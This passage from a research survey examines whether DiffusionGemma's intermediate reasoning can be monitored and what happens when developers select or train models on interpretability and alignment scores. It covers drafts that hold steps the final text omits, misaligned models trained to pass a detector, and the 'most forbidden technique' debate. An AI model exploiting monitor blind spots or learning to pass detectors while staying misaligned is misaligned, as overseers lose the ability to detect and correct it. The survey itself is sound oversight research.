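This is good evidence that the vectors are mostly readable, but the first test used difficult benchmarks and the second used ordinary chat, so the classification may not hold for the problems where hidden reasoning would help most. The classification is also loose, because a comma or the word "the" will often match something within ten positions. A null baseline would help, such as comparing the tokens with the final text of an unrelated response.

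The first test also shows only that the model doesn't need the extra information on these benchmarks, and the released model still passes that information on. A developer would have a stronger case for relying on the lower depth figure if they ran the model with the limit switched on.

A follow-up study, *Does DiffusionGemma do latent reasoning*, strengthens the main result. It limited the vectors more severely, and the model often got stuck repeating one token. A gentler sampling procedure with up to 96 steps largely prevented this, and the model then performed well with only the most likely token kept.

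The same researchers also found rare cases where the less likely tokens mattered. They asked the model to pick a letter and then write the letter three places later, and it wrote G and J. Partway through, they raised the probability of H as the first letter while leaving G the most likely. At the next step, the second letter changed from J to K, which is three places after H. In another case, the model began a palindrome about falling leaves but switched to "All for one and one for all". When the researchers removed the second phrase's probability early enough, the model did not switch. The vectors in these cases were still mixtures of recognisable tokens, but a monitor that checked only the most likely token would have missed the alternative.

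### Judging readability by design

*An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) would give DiffusionGemma a high depth despite these results. Under its definition, a state is readable only if it consists of tokens that got their meaning from training on human-understandable material, and if nobody has since changed the model to use those tokens as another kind of data. A weighted mixture of embeddings does not meet this definition, but the states of text-diffusion models that pass only tokens between steps, such as LLaDA and Dream, do. Sheffield and colleagues value the attempt to interpret DiffusionGemma's vectors, but doubt that such methods can fully replace readable reasoning and expect them to work less well on larger models.

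Developers can apply this rule before they train a model, whereas the tests on DiffusionGemma needed a finished one. But the rule doesn't account for the text the model produces. As Sheffield and colleagues acknowledge, a model's depth would stay the same even if its written reasoning became gibberish during training. Their rule is therefore more useful for deciding what to build, while tests like those on DiffusionGemma are more useful for deciding how to monitor an existing model.

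The choice of rule matters because developers have started to cite depth in public. Sheffield and colleagues quote OpenAI's chief scientist, who answered concerns about GPT-6 Astra's architecture by saying its depth was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. To assess such a figure properly, outsiders need to know which states the developer treats as readable and what the long chain does. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, for example, has an unusually high depth because it repeatedly rescales small sets of 16 numbers. Sheffield and colleagues consider this a flaw in their measure, since an operation that small can't do dangerous reasoning.

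### Similar monitorability

Engels and colleagues also ran the public version of OpenAI's monitorability tests, in which a monitor reads the model's reasoning and answer. DiffusionGemma and Gemma 4 got similar scores, though DiffusionGemma's reasoning was shorter.

The result is based on only six of the twelve data sets. Five of the others were excluded because at least one model didn't respond enough to the change in the prompt. The sixth excluded data set was the only one that tested whether a monitor notices deception about a task. DiffusionGemma never misbehaved on it, so the comparison doesn't show how easily a monitor would catch DiffusionGemma if it did misbehave.

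The responses also spanned many canvases. DiffusionGemma writes its canvases in order, so over a long response it works much like an autoregressive model. It might be harder to monitor when all of its reasoning fits in one canvas, but these tests didn't measure that.

### Reconstructing how the model reached an answer

Even if every snapshot is readable, it can be hard to work out how one led to the next. The researchers asked DiffusionGemma how many square numbers lie between 400 and 800, and told it to give the answer before the reasoning. It first settled on 9, then filled in the reasoning below and changed the answer to 8. In the finished text, the answer comes before the explanation, even though the model had used the explanation to correct the answer.

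In another case, the model had to continue a number sequence in which each term depends on earlier ones, while writing "Gold" in place of any final digit 3. It sometimes wrote the 3 first, used it to calculate later terms, and then replaced it. A monitor would need the intermediate drafts to see this step, because the 3 doesn't appear in the final text.

The order in which tokens settle is only of limited help. In *Neither Parallel Nor Sequential*, Asaria, Salomone and Gandhi (2026) compared this order with the order of the text, using a correlation that is 1 for strict left-to-right writing and 0 for no relation. The correlation was between 0.43 and 0.60 for maths, code, factual questions and open-ended requests, and about −0.04 for JSON, a structured data format. The model often accepted a dozen or more tokens in the same step, and the recorded order doesn't show which of them influenced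 the others.

The reasoning may also have little to do with the answer. *Does DiffusionGemma do latent reasoning* replaced parts of the reasoning with random tokens and checked whether the answer changed. On easier problems, the answer tended to settle early and stay the same after the replacement, while on harder problems it tended to settle later and depend more on the reasoning. This is fairly reassuring because monitoring matters most on hard tasks, but the finished text alone doesn't show whether a given answer depended on the reasoning.

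The *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* cites the study by Engels and colleagues as evidence that the model's algorithmic transparency is preserved. That claim is stronger than the study's conclusion. Engels and colleagues made some progress in understanding how DiffusionGemma reasons, but still consider it less algorithmically transparent than comparable autoregressive models.

### Choosing between the two models

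A developer could reasonably expect a monitor to learn about as much from DiffusionGemma's finished responses as from Gemma 4's, at least when the responses are long and the questions resemble the six tests. The developer could also treat most of DiffusionGemma's intermediate states as readable if the monitor can see the likely tokens at every step, but reading many drafts of each canvas would take a lot of computation. The developer couldn't conclude that the two models are equally transparent, because DiffusionGemma's drafts can contain steps that its final text leaves out.

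For many uses, speed and ability will probably matter more than interpretability. With reasoning switched on, DiffusionGemma generated 1,479 tokens per second, compared with 303 for an accelerated version of Gemma 4, but it scored 69.1% on the AIME 2026 maths competition, compared with 88.3% for Gemma 4. DiffusionGemma can also write one token at a time, though more slowly. A developer could use that mode for tasks that need closer oversight, but would have to test whether it is easier to monitor.

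The results are much weaker evidence about text diffusion in general because, as Engels and colleagues stress, they depend on this model's design and training. DiffusionGemma builds its vectors from token embeddings weighted by probability, which pushes them towards recognisable words. A future model might pass on vectors without that constraint, or work on much longer canvases. Extensive training that rewards only the final outcome could also make the vectors harder to read. The researchers therefore want developers to repeat these tests on each new model of this kind.

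## What happens when models are selected on such scores

Suppose a developer has a hundred checkpoints of a model and keeps the one with the highest interpretability score. The developer could also use the score to choose an architecture for each new generation of models, or reward a model during training for raising it. Each step optimizes more strongly for the score, which makes it more likely to rise without an improvement in the property the developer wanted.

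### Picking the best of many checkpoints

Let s be a checkpoint's score and w the wanted property, such as honesty, both in standard deviations from the average checkpoint. If the two are jointly normal, each follows a bell curve and a straight line relates them:

w = ρs + noise

Here ρ is the correlation between the score and w, and the noise is independent of the score. On average, the highest of N scores equals the expected maximum of N standard normal draws. The noise averages zero, so the expected gain in w is ρ times that maximum.

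If the correlation ρ between the score and the wanted property is 0.3, picking the best of 10 checkpoints raises the score by 1.54 standard deviations and the property by 0.46 on average. Picking the best of 100 raises them by 2.51 and 0.75. In both cases, the property improves less than a third as much as the score. If ρ is negative, selection makes the property worse. Zimmermann and colleagues found a correlation of about −0.5 between readability and accuracy in image models. At that correlation, picking the most readable of 10 models would lower accuracy by 0.77 standard deviations on average. Nobody knows what ρ is when the wanted property is safety.

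Some of the rise in the score may be measurement error. If exactly half the neurons in each of ten checkpoints are readable, and raters judge 60 neurons from each, the sampling error has a standard deviation of about 6.5 percentage points. The highest-scoring checkpoint will then appear to have about 60% readable neurons instead of 50%.

Under Goodhart's law, a measure becomes less reliable once people use it as a target. In the normal case the effect is mild. The winner scores well partly because it has more of the wanted property and partly because of luck and irrelevant traits, but as long as ρ is positive, a larger pool still gives a better result.

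That can fail if a few candidates get very high scores for reasons unrelated to the wanted property. Suppose one checkpoint in 100, at random, has a fault that adds 10 standard deviations to its score without improving that property. The table gives the expected gain in the property, with ρ = 0.3 for everything except the fault.

| Pool | Best of 10 | Best of 100 | Random pick from the top 10 of 100 |
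|---|---|---|---|
| All scores normal | 0.46 | 0.75 | 0.52 |
| One checkpoint in 100 has the fault | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.48 |

When checkpoints can be faulty, searching a larger pool makes the result worse, because a pool of 100 has a 63% chance of containing a faulty checkpoint, which then scores highest and is selected. Picking at random from the top ten gives up some of the gain when no checkpoint is faulty, but protects against selecting a faulty one.

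The straight line can also fail, as it did for the ResNet-50 that was most readable very early in training. Checkpoints from one run also resemble each other, so a hundred of them may offer no more variety than ten independent models.

### A bonus for one architecture

Method bias can also determine which architecture is selected. Suppose two families of models are equally good, but the measuring method suits the first better and adds one standard deviation to its scores. If the developer draws one model from each family, the difference between their scores has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of √2, so the model from the first family scores higher about 76% of the time.

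A bigger search makes this worse. If the developer takes the best of ten models from each family, the favoured family has the top score about 89% of the time. The best of ten scores varies less than a single score does, so the constant bonus matters more. A company that repeated this selection for several generations would almost certainly end up with the favoured architecture, and might conclude that it was more interpretable.

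The simplest remedy is to use the score only to compare models within an architecture family, then choose among the top models from each family on other grounds. This doesn't show which architecture is easier to understand, but the bonus that the score gives some architectures no longer determines the choice.

### Why picking is gentler than training

Choosing one of N checkpoints conveys at most log₂ N bits of information, which is enough to record the choice. For 100 checkpoints, that is about 6.6 bits. A flawed score can affect the final model only through that one choice, and no training has pushed the candidates towards exploiting its flaws. Training on the score, by contrast, applies it thousands of times while adjusting billions of weights, so it can accumulate changes that only raise the score.

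Repeated rounds of selection narrow the difference. Picking the best of ten models in each of five rounds provides up to 16.6 bits, as many as picking one model from 100,000. Repeated rounds can also raise the score further. If each generation varies by one standard deviation around the previous winner, five rounds raise the score by 7.7 standard deviations, compared with about 4.4 for the best of 100,000. A correlation measured in the first generation is weak evidence about models so far outside its range. Model designers also add to the selection pressure by trying changes they expect to raise the score. After SoLU, Elhage and colleagues came to distrust their own metric for this kind of work.

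Choosing training data by a score is closer to training than to picking a checkpoint. Goodfire's *Probe-based data attribution* ranks preference data with a probe, a small classifier that reads one property from a model's activations. The researchers removed the 30,000 top-ranked examples, or swapped their preferred and rejected answers, and repeated the training. Choosing 30,000 examples can convey many thousands of bits of information.

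*Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* compares using an alignment test to select models with training models to pass it. Suppose 10% of training ideas produce an aligned model, and the test passes 90% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned ones. A developer who discards failures and tries new ideas until a model passes has a 50% chance of ending up with an aligned one. The post argues that if the developer instead trained the model to pass, the chance would probably stay near 10%, assuming a small change could make any misaligned model that fails the test pass while remaining misaligned.

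The 50% figure assumes that the ideas succeed or fail independently, which is optimistic. Suppose instead that either 20% of the ideas work or none do, with equal probability. The average is still 10%, but a developer who keeps trying until a model passes now has only about a 35% chance of getting an aligned one, because if none of the ideas work, a misaligned model eventually passes.

A reply, *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, points out that training on a test can also change how many models are aligned in the first place:

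odds of alignment after passing = odds before the test × (pass rate of aligned models / pass rate of misaligned models)

In the example, the odds that a model that passes the test is aligned are 1/9 × 9 = 1, a probability of 50%. If training on the test reduced the ratio to 1, making the test useless, but raised the share of aligned models from 10% to 60%, the developer would be better off. Selection therefore isn't always the better choice. But the developer would need another measure to find out that the share had reached 60%, because the test could no longer show it.

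### Raising and lowering class selectivity

Researchers have tested what happens when training pushes on an interpretability measure directly. An early example is Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, which studied class selectivity in convolutional image networks. Many researchers had treated units that respond mainly to one class of picture as a sign of how a network works. For each unit, the selectivity index is:

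SI = (m − r) / (m + r)

where m is the unit's average activation on its favourite class and r is its average on all the others. A unit that responds equally to every class scores 0, and one that responds to a single class scores 1.

Leavitt and Morcos added average selectivity to the training objective, with a setting that could reward or penalise it, and trained 20 networks at each setting. In a ResNet18 trained on Tiny ImageNet, a moderate penalty cut selectivity from 0.35 to 0.22 and raised accuracy from 51.6% to 53.6%. A stronger penalty cut selectivity to 0.12 and left accuracy about the same as with no penalty. Rewarding selectivity lowered accuracy even at the weakest setting, and the strongest reward cut it to about 25%.

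Leavitt and Morcos checked whether the penalty had only rotated selectivity out of single units and into mixtures of them, as in the AlexNet experiment. They searched for the mixtures with the highest selectivity and found that this maximum also fell as the penalty grew, except in the last two convolutional layers, where it hardly changed. In most of the network, the penalty therefore seems to have removed selectivity rather than just moving it into mixtures.

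This is much better evidence than a correlation, because the researchers changed selectivity directly. A developer who assumed that more selective units make a better classifier would have been wrong about the effects of both raising and lowering selectivity. But the result doesn't show that readable networks are less accurate, because a unit can be easy to interpret and still have a low selectivity index. For example, a unit that detects fur is easy to name but scores low because it responds to many kinds of animal.

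### Training on what a probe reads

Newer experiments train language models on probe scores. Each score measures one property, and researchers want to know whether they can still read that property from the model after training.

Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, trained Gemma 3 1B to give less toxic replies to toxic comments. The model generated five replies to each comment. Either a text classifier, a single probe or the average of ten probes picked the least and most toxic replies, and the model was trained to prefer the least toxic one. Wehner and Fritz then tested probes that had not been used in the training, some made before it and some after. Each score is the chance that a probe ranks a toxic reply above a harmless one, so guessing gives 0.5.

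| Judge | Toxic replies (23% before training) | Held-out probes made before | New probes made after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | 11% | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| One probe | 14% | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| Ten probes | 15% | 0.994 | 0.992 |

Surprisingly, toxicity was easiest to read in the models trained on probes. Wehner and Fritz suggest that a model can't tell good replies from bad ones without keeping the information the probes use. They ran each version once and measured toxicity on 100 prompts, so the order of the three could easily change, and the gap between 11% and 15% is well within the noise.

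The text-classifier row serves as a control. It shows that ordinary training can make probes less accurate even if nobody trains on them, so any loss of accuracy in the other two rows may not be due to probe training.

A second experiment added the probe's output to the loss as a penalty, so training could lower that output by adjusting the activations directly. The penalty had little effect on the model's behaviour. As the model trained on toxic comments, its rate of toxic replies rose to 35%, compared with 38% without the penalty. The probes used in training became slightly less accurate, scoring 0.942 to 0.958, compared with 0.974 after ordinary training. Retraining mostly restored the accuracy, with new probes scoring 0.957 to 0.973.

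Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, used probes on a larger model, Gemma 3 12B, to reduce hallucinations (made-up facts). One pair of probes finds factual claims in a response and estimates which are false. The model then has to keep, retract or correct each claim they flag. Two more probes grade its retractions and corrections, and these grades form part of the reward in reinforcement learning.

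The full system produced 58% fewer hallucinations than the original model. Only 10 of those percentage points came from the model making fewer mistakes unprompted. Another 35 came from inserting corrections while the model was still writing, which made the rest of the response more careful, and 13 came from the corrections themselves. Adding the same monitoring and corrections to the original model reduced hallucinations by about 31%, so training on the probes doesn't account for the whole 58%.

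Prasad and colleagues also used the probes for selection, generating up to 256 attempts at each correction and keeping the one the probes rated highest. This applies at most 8 bits of selection per correction. The success rate was still rising at 256 attempts, with no sign of the decline that a badly flawed score would cause. It was then almost 15 points higher than when the model graded its own attempts in words. However, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro both labelled the data for the probes and graded the final results, so a mistake it made consistently would have looked like a success. The team checked samples by hand, which reduces this worry but doesn't remove it.

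### The dispute over intentional design

Prasad and colleagues work at Goodfire, an interpretability company. Goodfire presents the method as its first concrete demonstration of "intentional design", an idea it describes in *Intentionally designing the future of AI*. Developers currently train a model, test it, adjust the training and try again. Goodfire wants to use interpretability tools during training to see what a model is about to learn from each example, so that developers can accept some of it and reject the rest.

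Goodfire's example is a text that does arithmetic in the style of a pirate. A model trained on many such texts gets better at arithmetic and also starts to talk like a pirate. Goodfire breaks the proposed model update down into SAE features, so that someone can see the pirate features and ask for the arithmetic alone. Deleting the pirate directions from the update fails, because the model learns the style another way. Goodfire therefore looks for methods that don't work against training, and says it has some that work on fairly simple behaviours. It also argues that intentional design would give interpretability research a useful test, since researchers could see whether their tools produced the training results they wanted.

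Critics think selecting models on interpretability scores will make interpretability tools less reliable. Developers need these tools to find out whether a model is misbehaving, and a model trained to satisfy them may learn to score well without behaving well. The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in 2022 that "optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability". In 2025 the writer Zvi Mowshowitz called training on interpretability "the most forbidden technique" and said developers should train only on a model's final output.

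Byrnes quotes both in *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (Byrnes, 2026) and agrees with them about straightforward uses in language models, but thinks a different design could avoid the problem. Believing that a friend is suffering can itself be unpleasant, which affects what a person wants without directly changing what they believe. Similarly, if an AI had separate systems for beliefs and desires, a reward based on a reading of its beliefs could change only its desires. Byrnes acknowledges that such a system could still learn to repeat any plan that the reading happened to miss. Language models have no such separation, so this is a research proposal, not a defence of current methods.

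One of Goodfire's two replies to the critics is that the damage is avoidable. Prasad and colleagues ran the reward probes on a frozen copy of the original model as it read the trained model's text, so the trained model couldn't raise its reward just by changing its own activations. After training, the probes chose corrections equally well from either model's activations, but that comparison used a single training run. Prasad and colleagues accept that longer training might change the result.

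The other reply is to use different tools for training and testing. Training tools have to use little compute, so Goodfire suggests SAEs and similar methods for training. For a final audit, it suggests slower, more powerful tools, such as AI agents that investigate a model's internals. It admits that this is still hypothetical, and that tools which share an assumption about how models store information could fail together.

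The argument resumed in July 2026, when Goodfire announced a private beta of Silico, a training platform on which it had reproduced the hallucination method. *The most forbidden technique is not always forbidden* rejects a complete ban, on the grounds that all alignment training uses some imperfect measure. It argues that developers should always hold back other measures that are uncorrelated with the ones they train on. This rule is sensible but hard to follow, because two measures can miss the same problems without anyone knowing.

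The evidence so far supports Goodfire on the narrow point that one round of training on probes needn't ruin them, but it is less relevant to the critics' main concern. Hallucinations are a convenient test because someone can look up the facts. A developer who trained a model on a deception probe might have no comparable way to tell whether the model had become more honest or the probe less accurate. Until researchers have tested that, developers shouldn't rely on the same tools to train a model and to decide whether to release it.

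### Safeguards

The easiest safeguard is to score the winner again on new data, preferably with a different explainer. In the example of ten identical checkpoints, the winner's second score would fall back to about 50%. Rescoring can matter a lot in practice. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim found that most of the rules that had passed for a dense model's weights failed on new text.

After training on a score, developers can use held-out probes or make new ones. Wehner and Fritz conclude that retraining the probes is usually enough. Their penalty experiment supports this, but in all three rows of their table the new probes did slightly or clearly worse than the held-out ones. Keeping both would be safer. *Don't you mean the most conditionally forbidden technique* adds that developers should keep the model from before the training and run their evaluations on it.

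Null baselines can cover the selection step as well as the score. A developer can measure one checkpoint ten times with different samples, pick the best result, and see how much the score appears to improve. A checkpoint that is actually better should improve by more than that. Each architecture also needs its own baseline, as ResNet-50 and ViT-B/32 did.

Another approach is to plant known faults and count how many the test finds. *Calibrating alignment evals* gives the example of a model that passes 97% of an evaluation. If the evaluation catches 99% of faults and raises no false alarms, the true fault rate is about 3%, but if it catches only 60%, the rate is 5%. Realistic faults are hard to plant. Detection also depends on how researchers planted the faults (*The Model Organism Lottery*), so a tool's success on artificial faults may overstate its success on natural ones.

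Behavioural checks can catch a score that rose for the wrong reason. A model could hallucinate less just by making fewer claims, so Prasad and colleagues counted the claims. The trained model averaged 63.4 per response without inserted corrections, and the original averaged 63.6. In a blind comparison of 1,000 pairs of responses, Gemini chose the trained model's response 50.9% of the time. Most benchmark scores changed little, though MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 69.2 to 67.2. Such checks would also catch a trade-off like the one in Anwar and colleagues' coding model, where the version with the highest monitorability score raised far more false alarms.

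Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* argues that people will need to see bad behaviour before they take expensive action, though internal evidence can still guide researchers and help explain what went wrong. It warns that someone who searches hard enough may be able to make any model look misaligned. A developer comparing two models should therefore search equally hard for bad behaviour in both, and report how many attempts each search took.
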